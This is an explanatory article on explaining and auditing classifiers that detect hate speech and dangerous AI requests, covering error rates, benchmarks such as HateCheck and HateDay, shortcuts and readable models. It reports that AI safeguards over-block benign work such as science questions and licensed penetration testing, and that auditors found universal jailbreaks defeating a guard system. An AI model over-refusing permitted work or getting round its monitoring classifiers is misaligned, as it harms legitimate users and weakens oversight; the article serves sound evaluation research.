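# Explaining and auditing machine learning classifiers that detect harmful behaviour

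## How a classifier decides that behaviour is harmful

In machine learning, a classifier is a trained model that turns an input into a score or a label. Social media companies run classifiers over posts to find hate speech and abuse. Welfare agencies run them over benefit claims to pick out likely fraud for investigation. AI companies run them over people's requests to a chatbot and the chatbot's answers, to keep users from getting help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. In all these settings, there is far too much material for people to read. When a classifier makes a mistake, someone loses a post, a payment or an answer, or a real harm goes unnoticed.

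Explaining a classifier means finding out what determined its decisions and presenting it in a form people can use. In an audit, someone outside the team that runs the system examines it against stated criteria. Both are difficult, partly because a modern classifier can have millions or billions of numerical parameters that nobody wrote by hand, and partly because people disagree about what is harmful.

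Four designs are common among these classifiers. A simple readable model, such as a points table or a short decision tree, computes its score from a few named features that a person can check by hand. A fine-tuned text classifier is a language model trained first on general text and then on labelled examples of harm. A guard model is a language model trained or prompted to classify the requests to another AI system and that system's answers. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a language model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes while it processes text.

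### From post to sanction

*HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists the tweet "emigration is a catastrophy" among those that a hate speech classifier scored highly although human annotators had labelled them neutral. The example below uses this real tweet and the usual steps, but the scores are invented.

The work starts long before anyone posts the tweet. A team writes a policy on what counts as hate, and annotators apply it to thousands of older posts, giving each a label: 1 for harmful, 0 for harmless. In training, the model converts each post into a list of numbers, h, and computes a score between 0 and 1:

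s = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The weights w and the constant b start at more or less arbitrary values. For every post, a training algorithm computes a penalty, −log s if the label is 1 and −log(1 − s) if it is 0, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. In a fine-tuned text classifier, the algorithm also adjusts the parameters that produce h. After many rounds, posts that resemble the ones the annotators marked as harmful get high scores. This procedure doesn't tie the score to the annotators' reasons for choosing a label. The tweet about emigration probably ended up near the top because it is a couple of letters away from a familiar complaint about immigration.

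Suppose a classifier gives a tweet a score of 0.92 for hatefulness. It flags the tweet if the platform has set the threshold at 0.8, but not if the threshold is 0.95. A score of 0.92 also doesn't mean there is a 92% chance that the tweet is hateful. Training sets usually contain a much larger share of harmful examples than ordinary traffic does, so the scores are too high in use unless the developers correct for the difference.

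A platform may remove a flagged post at once or send it to a human reviewer, who upholds or clears the flag. If the flag stands, the platform deletes the post, shows it to fewer people, or suspends the account. The author can appeal, and a successful appeal may later serve as a new training label. But only people whose posts the platform acted on have a reason to appeal. A hateful post that scored too low to be flagged, say 0.3, stays up, and the platform learns of it only if a user reports it or someone finds it while reviewing a random sample.

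An AI service runs much the same chain within seconds. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which accompanied the GPT-5.6 language models and covers their tests and safeguards, describes a fast classifier that first determines whether a message concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a guard model classifies the response under a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it is high-risk. On the two larger models, probes also check the model's activations while it writes the answer. If the activations suggest harmful content, the system stops streaming text to the user until a separate check confirms or dismisses the suspicion. After these automatic steps, accounts that reach a defined level of risk go to deeper automated review and in some cases to a person, and OpenAI may then restrict, suspend or ban them.

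### Counting the errors

A classifier can flag a harmless input (a false positive) or let a harmful one pass (a false negative). Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, use the terms over-moderation and under-moderation for the same two failures on platforms. Four quantities describe how often they happen:

- Prevalence, p, is the share of all inputs that really are harmful.
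- Recall, r, is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier flags.
- The false positive rate, f, is the share of harmless inputs that the classifier flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are harmful.

Of all inputs, a share pr is harmful and flagged, and a share (1 − p)f is harmless and flagged. Hence:

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Tonneau and colleagues found that an average of 0.7% of tweets were hateful in random samples from one day on Twitter. At that prevalence, 100,000 posts include 700 harmful ones and 99,300 harmless ones. A classifier with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 630 of the harmful posts and 4,965 of the harmless ones. Its precision is 630 out of 5,595, or about 11%. If the developers bring the false positive rate down to 1%, the false flags fall to 993 and precision rises to about 39%, but most flags are still wrong.

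Plain accuracy, the share of posts that the classifier gets right, does not show any of this. In the 5% case it is about 95%, which is lower than the 99.3% that a program would score if it never flagged anything.

Moving the threshold does not solve the problem, because lowering it raises both recall and the false positive rate. Tonneau and colleagues measured this trade-off for the best publicly available hate speech classifiers. To catch more than 80% of hateful tweets, reviewers would have to read at least 10% of all tweets posted in a day, which for English came to 5.1 million. At the average prevalence, roughly one in eighteen of the tweets they read would be hateful. If they read only 1% of tweets, they would catch between 20% and 40% of the hateful ones in most of the languages and countries studied. Platforms may do better with their private models and data.

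AI companies also have to decide how many benign requests to block in order to catch more dangerous ones. In its published account of the cybersecurity classifiers around Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes a "safety margin", a band of requests, many of them benign, that the classifiers block so that they miss fewer dangerous ones. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models and accepted that there would be more false positives.

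How many more is hard to establish. OpenAI reports that the monitoring system around GPT-5.6 reached a recall of 94.8% on a biology test set and 80.6% on a cybersecurity one, but gives no false positive rate alongside those figures. (The test sets were deliberately difficult, so recall on ordinary traffic may differ.) Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 discusses false positives, defined as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. It reports that Fable 5.1 has fewer of them than Fable 5 had at launch, and that Fable 5.1's safeguards trigger more readily than those of Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model. The card makes these comparisons in words and charts, using selected cybersecurity traffic, and does not state a false positive rate for traffic as a whole.

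In the July 2026 system card for Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model refused 0.09% of benign test prompts through Anthropic's API and 0.47% on the claude.ai website. The company ran those tests without its production safeguards, so the rates measure the model's own refusals, not the errors of the classifiers around it.

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper on Anthropic's classifiers presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. This is the closest published figure to a false positive rate. It includes justified refusals as well as mistaken ones, so the false positive rate on that traffic should be no higher than about 0.05%. For the previous generation of classifiers, Anthropic reports a 0.38% increase in refusals of harmless queries.

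Whether 0.05% is low enough depends on prevalence, and some kinds of harm are much rarer than hate on Twitter. OpenAI, for instance, forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with its largest GPT-5.6 model would violate its harassment policy. That is a forecast about the model's answers, made with automatic labels that OpenAI itself regards as less precise for rare behaviour, but it gives an idea of the scale. With recall held at 90%, precision works out as follows:

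| Prevalence | f = 5% | f = 1% | f = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 in 100,000 | 11% | 39% | 93% |
| 8.6 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 13% |

An average over all traffic can also hide a subject on which a classifier often misfires. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of Claude Fable 5, reports that turning the safeguards on reduced the model's accuracy from 93.18% to 55.56% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. If the safeguards account for the whole drop, they interfered with at least 37 of every 100 questions. A chemist or biologist presumably encounters a much higher false positive rate than someone asking for travel tips.

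### Harmful by whose standard

All of these rates depend on knowing which inputs are actually harmful. In practice, testers compare the classifier's decisions with labels that people or, increasingly, another model assigned by applying a written policy, and they count any disagreement as an error.

Tonneau and colleagues took more care over their standard than most. They gave 36 annotators extensive guidelines and trained them until their agreement reached a set level. They then had three people label each tweet and used the majority label. All three agreed on 93.4% of tweets. The other 6.6% is a group more than nine times the size of the hateful class. Much of the disagreement may have been over whether tweets were offensive or neutral, but for a harm this rare, even a little disagreement can shift the measured error rates considerably.

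The wording of the policy matters at least as much. Under the *HATEDAY* guidelines, political groups can be targets of hate, so "Greens are vermin" counts as hateful. Political hate makes up 66% of all hate in the German sample. Under a policy limited to characteristics such as race, religion and gender, most of those tweets would count only as insults, and a classifier that flagged them would have a much higher false positive rate with the same parameters. Hartmann and colleagues call hate speech a contested concept that varies with the community, the speaker and the political institutions around them.

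Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Writing ransomware is prohibited use, and fixing a known bug is benign use. Testing a company's defences by breaking in is high-risk dual use. Whether it is legitimate depends on who is doing it and with whose permission, which the text of a request rarely establishes. Fable 5's classifiers were meant to block it anyway, so by that standard a flag is correct even when it stops a professional tester with a signed contract.

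Standards for harmful behaviour also change. The policy for Fable 5 called for blocking searches for software vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find. From Opus 5 onwards, Anthropic has permitted vulnerability discovery in source code, so a request that was correctly flagged under the old policy would be a false positive under the new one. In August 2026, Anthropic described a similar revision for biology. It consulted experts on changes to the written policy, built new training data from the revised text and retrained the classifier, which now flags many fewer benign requests.

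Someone who objects to a flag may be saying that the classifier misapplied the policy, or that the policy is wrong. Evidence about what determined the score helps only with the first complaint. The second has to be raised with the people who wrote the policy.

### Transparent, explained, auditable

Transparency, explanation and auditability are separate properties, and it is possible to have one without the others, although discussions of these systems often conflate them. A system is transparent if its operator discloses how it works: the policy, training data, design and threshold. A decision is explained if someone gives a reason for that particular case. A system is auditable if an outsider can check claims about it.

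Anthropic publishes a list of permitted and blocked cybersecurity uses, but a programmer cannot learn from it which part of her request triggered the classifier. A notice attached to the blocked request might show her. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's announcement that flagged requests through its programming interface would return a reason for the refusal. The programmer still cannot test whether the stated reason drove the classifier's score. In the same announcement, Anthropic apologised for launching Fable 5 with safeguards that users could not see. It had chosen hidden safeguards because people can probe visible ones for weaknesses, and it expected that making them visible would, for a while, increase the number of harmless requests flagged by mistake.

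Classifiers can be audited with very little disclosure. Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services and recorded the responses, with no access to the underlying models. This let them measure over- and under-moderation, but not determine what inside the models caused it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had more access when it tested GPT-5.6. OpenAI gave it the exact wording of the policy, the guard model's written reasoning and the classifier's labels in real time, none of which ordinary users had. In every round of testing reported at launch, the institute found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain, meaning prompts that defeat the safeguards across many requests, often within hours.

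The usefulness of an explanation depends on who receives it. A reviewer working through a queue needs to see the passage and the rule at issue quickly. The reviewer also needs to know the queue's precision, because anyone who assumes that flags are usually right will do badly when eight in nine are wrong. Someone whose post was removed needs to know which rule the platform applied to which words and where to send an objection, and has little use for a table of weights. Developers need to know what thousands of errors have in common more than they need the details of any single case. If the letters in "emigration" push scores up, they need an explanation that reflects the model's actual computation, even if a layperson would find it unconvincing.

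An auditor needs to verify each of these explanations independently. To do this, she must be able to submit her own inputs, find out which policy and threshold applied on a given date, and randomly sample the inputs the classifier did not flag. She can estimate precision from the flagged inputs alone, but not recall, because the harmful inputs the classifier missed are among the unflagged ones, which nobody has examined.

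## Performance on data unlike the training data

A classifier's recall and false positive rate depend on the inputs as well as the model. A classifier that did well on its developers' test data may miss far more harmful posts after deployment, or flag far more harmless ones, if the posts differ from its training data. Researchers call this difference distribution shift.

### What changes between training and use

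The topics and targets of hate can differ between the training data and the data a classifier is used on. Tonneau and colleagues found that hate against political groups was more common on Twitter than in academic datasets for two thirds of the languages and countries they studied. A classifier trained mostly on religious and racial hate has had few examples of political hate to learn from.

Vocabulary changes over time. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", a word for ham that became a political insult. In older training text, the word mostly refers to food.

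Toxicity scores can also vary with dialect. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) cites a 2019 finding by Sap and colleagues that publicly available detectors tended to give higher toxicity scores to posts in African American Vernacular English.

When a classifier is moved to another platform, the rules can change as well as the posts. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) uses a dataset of paired Reddit comments in which one comment of each pair breaks a named rule of its community. A community without that rule might allow the same comment, and a classifier trained on the first community would then be wrong to flag it.

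Finally, prevalence can differ from that in the training data. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) reports that 5.8% of the tweets in one widely used training set are hateful. At that prevalence, the earlier example classifier (90% recall, 5% false positive rate) would have a precision of about 53%, compared with 11% on Twitter.

### How a classifier learns shortcuts

Because harmful posts are rare, people who build datasets often search for them by keyword. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) explains that certain words therefore appear much more often in the posts labelled toxic than in toxic speech generally, and classifiers learn to react to them. *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (2024) notes that, in one case, "football" and "commentator" were among the words most strongly correlated with the hateful label. Wiegand and colleagues, who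 discovered this in 2019, attributed it to narrow sampling.

The training algorithm cannot detect that "football" is irrelevant to whether a post is hateful. If four in five training posts containing the word are hateful, raising the word's weight lowers the penalty on four posts for every one on which it raises the penalty, so the algorithm raises the weight. A pattern like this, which predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with harm, is called a shortcut.

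A random train-test split cannot reveal the problem. The developers shuffle the dataset, train on perhaps 80% of it and test on the rest. Since both parts come from the same pool, about four in five "football" posts in the test part are hateful too, so the shortcut still produces correct answers. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) makes this point about text classifiers in general. A random split does expose a classifier that has merely memorised its training posts, and it gives a fair estimate of performance on new posts collected and labelled in the same way.

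Researchers can look for shortcuts directly. *UNMASK* (2026) examined two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned on comments labelled for toxicity. The method identified ten suspicious patterns and intervened on them to see whether the predictions changed. All ten affected both models. Terms for sexual orientation changed BERT's predicted probability by about 49 points, and frequent use of "you" changed it by about 40. The largest effect, 67 points, came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". These may not be a shortcut, since an insult is often what makes a comment toxic.

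### Tests that go beyond a random split

In leave-one-dataset-out testing, researchers collect several datasets D₁ to D_K, train on all but one of them and test on the one they left out. They repeat this for every dataset:

LODOᵢ = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

Here f₋ᵢ is the classifier trained on every dataset except Dᵢ, and M is a measure such as recall. If "football" predicts hate in only one dataset, a classifier that relies on it should lose accuracy on the others. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) applies this protocol to malicious-prompt classifiers, including probes, and measures the gap between these scores and those from ordinary cross-validation (repeated random splits).

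A classifier may score low on a dataset left out of training because the posts are unfamiliar or because the annotators used a different definition of harm. A high score doesn't prove that the classifier will work on new data, because several datasets can share a shortcut if their builders searched for the same keywords.

Functional tests check one ability at a time. To build HateCheck, Röttger and colleagues reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations that deal with online hate. They listed 59 abilities that a detector might need and kept 29 for which they could write clear test cases. Eighteen of the tests contain hateful text, such as threats or misspelled abuse, and the other eleven contain harmless text that resembles it.

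Most cases come from templates. The template "I hate [group]" produces one hateful sentence for each of seven protected groups, and a matching template produces harmless ones such as "I love immigrants". Five annotators checked each case. The researchers then removed the disputed cases and others from the same templates, which left 3,728 cases.

"HateCheck: Functional Tests for Hate Speech Detection Models" evaluates two BERT models, each fine-tuned on a different Twitter dataset. On random splits, their macro F1 scores were similar, at 70.8 and 70.3. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro F1 averages it over the hateful and harmless classes.) On HateCheck, the models were weakest on different groups. The first classified only 35% of the template cases about women correctly, compared with 69% to 74% for the other groups. The second was weakest on disabled people, at 37%.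 Since the models had the same architecture, the difference presumably came from the training data.

Both models also misclassified about seven in eight test cases that negate a hateful statement, such as "No [group] deserves to die". Perspective, Google's widely used toxicity scoring service, did worse, getting 3.8% of these cases right in December 2020. These results are for old models, but the test suite is still in use, and *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends it to ten languages.

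Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result on their test cases shows only that a model lacks a particular weakness. The cases average about nine words, include no surrounding conversation, and cover only failures that someone anticipated.

Worst-group accuracy looks for groups that an average conceals. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift, popularised it for toxicity detection with a dataset called CivilComments. This dataset contains 450,000 online comments, with labels for toxicity and for mentions of eight demographic identities, such as Muslim, Black or LGBTQ. Each identity gives two groups, toxic and non-toxic comments that mention it, for 16 in all. The score is the lowest accuracy among them:

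worst-group accuracy = min over g of (correct decisions in group g / comments in group g)

Splitting the groups by label matters because a classifier can have the same accuracy for two identities while making opposite kinds of error. For example, it might wrongly flag many harmless comments about Muslims and miss many toxic comments about Christians.

*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) still reports the measure for several training methods. The test can reveal a shortcut based on identity words, but all 16 groups appear in the CivilComments training data, so it cannot show how a classifier handles a new group.

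Measuring a classifier's error rates on the platform where it will be used requires a random sample of that platform's real traffic, labelled by people. Labelling is expensive, because at a prevalence of 0.7% annotators have to read about 14,300 posts to find 100 hateful ones.

Many researchers reduce the work of labelling by first selecting which posts to label. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025), for instance, describes a "wild" dataset from the social network Mastodon. Its makers drew 15,000 posts at random, then used a language model's predictions to select a more balanced mix. This gives more harmful examples for the same amount of labelling, but the proportion of harmful posts no longer matches the platform's, and the selection favours harm that the model already recognises.

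*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) reports a precision of 83.7% on 1,000 posts that the social network Bluesky had labelled as harmful, but a recall of only 22.2% on 1,000 random posts from the full stream. Checking only the flagged posts would have made the service look effective. Both figures are approximate for the service as a whole, because the researchers balanced the flagged sample across nine kinds of harm and a random sample of 1,000 may contain few harmful posts.

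### HateDay: one day of Twitter

The most thorough test on random traffic uses HateDay, the dataset behind the prevalence and review figures given earlier. Tonneau and colleagues started with all 375 million tweets posted in 24 hours from 21 September 2022. They removed retweets, then drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and four countries (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States), 240,000 in total. Annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral.

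The researchers then tested up to five of the most downloaded public classifiers for each language or country, along with Perspective and two general language models, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23. They measured performance by average precision, which means ranking all posts from highest to lowest score, calculating the precision at each hateful post, and averaging those values. A perfect ranking gives 100%.

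Mean average precision was 9.4% on the random tweets. On existing academic datasets it was 40%, and on HateCheck 87.2%. Perspective was the best or nearly the best performer in all eight languages:

| Language | Academic datasets | HateCheck | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 40.1% | 96.9% | 37.7% |
| Spanish | 50.9% | 96.0% | 34.1% |
| German | 53.6% | 96.0% | 18.8% |
| Portuguese | 30.9% | 94.6% | 14.5% |
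| Indonesian | 65.5% | – | 11.1% |
| Arabic | 18.7% | 89.6% | 10.2% |
| English | 58.9% | 95.1% | 10.1% |
| Turkish (unsupported) | 31.4% | – | 6.5% |

Average precision depends heavily on prevalence. A random ranking scores roughly the prevalence, which is about 69% on the English HateCheck and 0.7% on HateDay. The 9.4% on HateDay is therefore about thirteen times better than chance, while the 87.2% on HateCheck is only modestly better, so the drop between them overstates the models' loss of ability. But prevalence is low in real traffic, and moderators who have to act on the flags need good precision at that prevalence. On HateDay, no threshold gave both precision and recall above 50% in any language or country.

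Offensive speech caused many of the false positives. On average, 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets were offensive but not hateful. They contained insults or swear words but did not attack anyone for belonging to a group. Academic datasets understate this problem if they contain too few such tweets. On Twitter, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones by 2.5 to 1 in French and 19 to 1 in Portuguese. Other false positives quoted hateful speech to report or condemn it.

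Another cause was the mismatch between the targets of hate in academic datasets and those on Twitter. In ten of the twelve samples, political hate made up a larger share of the missed tweets than of hate overall. Detection was better where the targets matched more closely (a correlation of 0.76). The amount of training data showed no significant relationship with performance.

This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from twelve data points, and prevalence may explain some of it. India had the highest prevalence (1.7%) and average precision (42.9%). The definition of hate also mattered. In Nigeria, a local classifier reached 30.9%, compared with 8.6% for Perspective, and the HateDay guidelines drew partly on the definition used to train that local classifier.

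The study covers text from a single platform on a single day. Some samples contain very few hateful tweets, from 31 for Kenya to 430 for India, so the scores for individual countries are uncertain. The public classifiers date from 2024 or earlier, and Llama 3.1 and Aya 23 had only 8 billion parameters each, because the researchers lacked the computing power for larger models. Llama and Aya scored between 1.2% and 7.6% across the eight languages, which is weak evidence of what a leading model can do now.

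### Stronger models on the same day

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) tested a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. They enlarged the dataset to 540,000 tweets from the same day and applied Twitter's policy, which protects groups such as nationalities and religions but not political ones. Under this narrower definition, the average prevalence of hate speech in the eight languages fell to 0.29%.

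GPT-5.1 achieved high recall only at very low precision, partly because hate was so rare in the data. At a prevalence of 0.29%, even a classifier with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 1% would have a precision of about 21%. The researchers may have lowered precision further by prompting the model to count "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group as hate, while the annotators' definition required a direct attack or the promotion of violence. They used a single prompt without labelled examples and asked for a yes or no, so they had no score threshold to adjust. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

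Models of this generation look much better on selected test sets. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) reports recall above 0.90 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on four benchmarks. This is consistent with the Twitter result, where GPT-5.1 also had high recall. Its weakness there was false positives among a huge number of harmless tweets, and such errors barely affect scores on a benchmark with a large share of harmful examples. Not all recent models have high recall, however. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models as moderators, gpt-5.4-mini missed nearly a fifth of the harmful content.

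### Decline over time

*HALTT* (2026) cites studies from 2020 and 2022 in which hate speech classifiers did sharply worse on posts written long before or after their training data. To check whether this also holds for newer models, Di Bonaventura and colleagues ran 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. The best model, GPT-4o, had an F1 score for the hateful class of 0.76 on posts from 2017 and 0.60 on posts from 2022.

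The published scores suggest that the fall in F1 may come mostly from a drop in the share of hateful posts, rather than from changing language. One of the 20 models, FLAN-T5-small, never correctly identified a hateful post. If it labelled every post harmless, its score on the harmless class implies that about 50% of posts were hateful in 2017 and 29% in 2022. With those shares, GPT-4o's recall would be roughly 81% in both years, and its false positive rate would rise from 31% in 2017 to 36% in 2022, too little to explain most of the fall. This reconstruction is rough, but it shows why a falling F1 score alone is weak evidence that a classifier has become outdated.

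The same researchers ran a more controlled test with 341 pairs of sentences. The second sentence in each pair replaces one expression with a recently coined term that means the same thing, so the label should not change. Six of the 20 models changed their label in more than 10% of pairs. GPT-4o did so in 9.4% and Perspective in 2.9%. A model's rank on four fixed benchmarks did not reliably predict its rank in either experiment. The correlations were mostly negative, but with only about 20 models, none could be distinguished from zero.

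### What helps

More varied training data helps if it resembles what the classifier will meet. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) reports that a moderation model matched leading systems on machine-written HateCheck-style cases after its developers added 10% of those cases to its training data. This shows that a known gap is easy to close, but not that the model would perform well on kinds of cases nobody has tested. Local data can matter more than model size. The review *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) cites a study of 150,000 Reddit comments in which small fine-tuned models beat larger models that were not fine-tuned by an average of 11.5% in accuracy and 25.7% in recall.

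Adding difficult training examples does not always help. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested four versions of a classifier trained on successive rounds of text that people had written to fool it. The three later versions did worse than the first on the dated Reddit posts.

Developers can also change the training method. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) describes a method that favours adjustments that help several groups at once. The method raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments by 4% over the best earlier method. Standard training had the highest average accuracy but the lowest worst-group accuracy, so a developer who compared only averages would have chosen it.

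If only prevalence has changed, developers can correct the scores without retraining. Let p be the prevalence in the training data and p′ the prevalence in use. The corrected score s′ follows from Bayes' rule:

s′ / (1 − s′) = s / (1 − s) × [p′ / (1 − p′)] / [p / (1 − p)]

If half of the training posts were hateful and the scores were accurate probabilities on that mix, a score of 0.92 corrects to about 0.075 when only 0.7% of posts are hateful. The developers can use the corrected scores to choose a threshold that reflects the actual prevalence. The correction keeps the posts in the same order, so it cannot improve the available trade-offs between precision and recall.

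Temperature scaling, another common correction, has a similar limit. It divides the input to the score formula (w·h + b in the earlier example) by a constant T, which makes a model more or less confident but never moves a score across 0.5. *Safety-Flag* reports that Llama 3.1 tended to flag everything, while a version with additional training on reasoning was more balanced. Temperature scaling alone could not have produced that change.

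To notice a shift after deployment, a team has to keep labelling new random samples. It should track recall and the false positive rate separately, because precision and F1 also change with prevalence. The samples have to be large. If 0.29% of tweets are hateful, a month's sample of 20,000 would contain only about 58 hateful ones, so a small decline in recall would be hard to tell from chance.

A classifier can also abstain by passing uncertain cases to a person. Mazzoni and Failla tested this with two models that return a confidence value with each decision. They measured how many decisions had a confidence of at least 0.8 and how accurate those decisions were. Jev's confidence values were useful for choosing what to review in several settings, although they did not consistently match its accuracy. Laya's were less useful for identifying errors. Unfamiliar inputs are the hardest case because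 a classifier that relies on a shortcut can assign high confidence to a post unlike anything in its training data.

Platforms can avoid relying on a classifier's confidence by sending the highest-scoring posts to human reviewers, who make every decision. Tonneau and colleagues found in the 2026 study that about half of all hateful tweets were among the top 3.2% by score. They simulated such a system, with three reviewers per tweet and priority for tweets already drawing attention. With the number of moderators Twitter reported in 2023, it would have prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hate across six languages. Preventing 80% of engagement with hate in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. They assumed that reviewers would act in time on every hateful tweet they saw. But the annotators agreed only moderately on what was hateful, so the real benefit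 would probably be smaller.

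## Readable models and scores for each part of the input

A shortcut like the word "football" is easiest to find in a linear model, because anyone can look up the weight of each word. A linear model multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results:

t = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The contribution of feature i is wᵢxᵢ. If the word "football" appears twice in a post and has a weight of 0.8, it contributes 1.6 to the total. This explanation is exact because the model computes the total by adding up these contributions.

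Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, presents a machine-learned points table, small enough to fit on an index card, for the risk that someone released from prison will be arrested again within three years. A person gets a point for having at least two prior arrests and another for being 18 to 24 at release, and loses a point for being 40 or older. Two further items concern prior arrests. One point means a risk of 50.0%, two points 73.1%, three 88.1% and four 95.3%. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, has two points and so a predicted risk of 73.1%. Without the point for age, the predicted risk would be 50.0%.

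The contributions add up exactly to the total, but the same contribution can change the probability by different amounts. Going from one point to two raises the risk by 23.1 percentage points, while going from three to four raises it by only 7.2. Large models are also hard to understand as a whole. If a text classifier has weights for 50,000 words, its operator can list the contributions to any one decision, but nobody can keep all the weights in mind.

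### The case for models that people can read

Rudin argues that organisations should not use models too complicated to read for decisions that seriously affect people's lives, at least where a readable model performs as well. She mainly objects to the usual way of explaining a complicated model, which is to build a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the simpler model always agreed with the original, it could replace it. If it agrees 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the person receiving the explanation can't tell which.

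Even an accurate imitation of a classifier may rely on different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a linear imitation can give weight to race even if COMPAS does not.

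She also disputes that readable models are less accurate. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences had similar error rates. The algorithm that found the list minimises this quantity:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if that rule corrects at least 1% of the training cases. Rudin suspects that good short models are common because a finite dataset usually allows many models of about equal accuracy, and a large, varied set of them probably includes a simple one. She presents this as an unproven theory.

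Her evidence is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as ages, dates and amounts. Benefit claims contain this kind of data. *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, a 2019 paper, makes the same recommendation but only for high-stakes decisions, and it treats online advertising, for example, as low-stakes. Moderation involves both kinds of decision, since a platform's classifier may hide one comment or end someone's livelihood by closing an account.

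The main reply is that language does not come in meaningful features. A linear model over single words gives "deserves" and "die" the same contributions in "[group] deserves to die" and "No [group] deserves to die". It can give "no" a negative weight, but then "no" also lowers the score of "No mercy for [group]". A model has to combine words to tell these sentences apart. Complex models can still fail at this, as the two BERT models tested on HateCheck got most negated sentences wrong.

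Another objection is that people can game a model they can read. Rudin answers that gaming is a sign of bad design, because if a credit score measures creditworthiness, people can raise it only by becoming more creditworthy. This answer works less well for hate speech. Someone who learns how much weight the model gives a slur can misspell it to lower the post's score without making the post less hateful.

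### Readable decisions on top of a language model

Some researchers use a large language model to interpret the text and a readable model only for the final decision. In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025) started with adjectives, such as "derogatory" and "prejudiced", that social scientists had compiled to describe hate speech and replies to it. For each text, they asked a language model whether each adjective applied and recorded the probability that its answer would begin with "yes". These probabilities became the features of several simple classifiers, including logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability.

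The table gives macro F1 scores for logistic regression on conventional text features, logistic regression on Llama 3.1's scores for the adjectives, and XLM-RoBERTa-large, a fine-tuned text classifier.

| Task | Conventional features | Adjectives | Fine-tuned classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| German tweets: offensive or not | 0.586 | 0.777 | 0.786 |
| Trolling: overt or covert | 0.556 | 0.671 | 0.680 |
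| Reddit: hate, neutral or counter speech | 0.413 | 0.577 | 0.572 |
| Counter speech: seven types | 0.322 | 0.602 | 0.746 |
| YouTube: counter speech or not | 0.693 | 0.723 | 0.781 |

On average, the adjectives closed almost four fifths of the gap between the ordinary linear model and the fine-tuned one. The improvement came from the language model that scores the adjectives, which nobody can read. When the older Llama 2 scored them, logistic regression fell from 0.671 to 0.356 on the trolling task, below the 0.515 of random guessing, although the final step was just as readable. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues propose replacing logistic regression with a small neural network. This model averages 0.685, and they call it fully transparent, but it has about 76,000 parameters and its adjectives no longer have simple additive contributions.

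Those tests used texts from the same datasets as the training data. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) also tested its system on other datasets. In this system, a language model answers ten yes-or-no questions about a text, for instance whether it targets someone for a protected characteristic and whether it is hostile. A decision tree combines the answers into a label. The system did worse than fine-tuned models on data like the training data, though the gap shrank with larger models. Its performance dropped less than theirs on other datasets, where it matched or beat them in several settings.

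A plausible reason is that the tree cannot learn that "football" predicts hate, because none of the ten questions is about football. The design also gives the author of a post a specific answer to dispute, such as a "yes" to the question about protected characteristics, but why the language model gave that answer remains unknown.

Concepts can also hide a shortcut. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes a method that automatically generates named concepts and trains a readable layer built from them to match an existing black box. If the black box relies on a shortcut, the readable layer may reproduce it under the name of a legitimate-sounding concept. The paper therefore recommends that people check the concepts before anyone uses them in consequential decisions.

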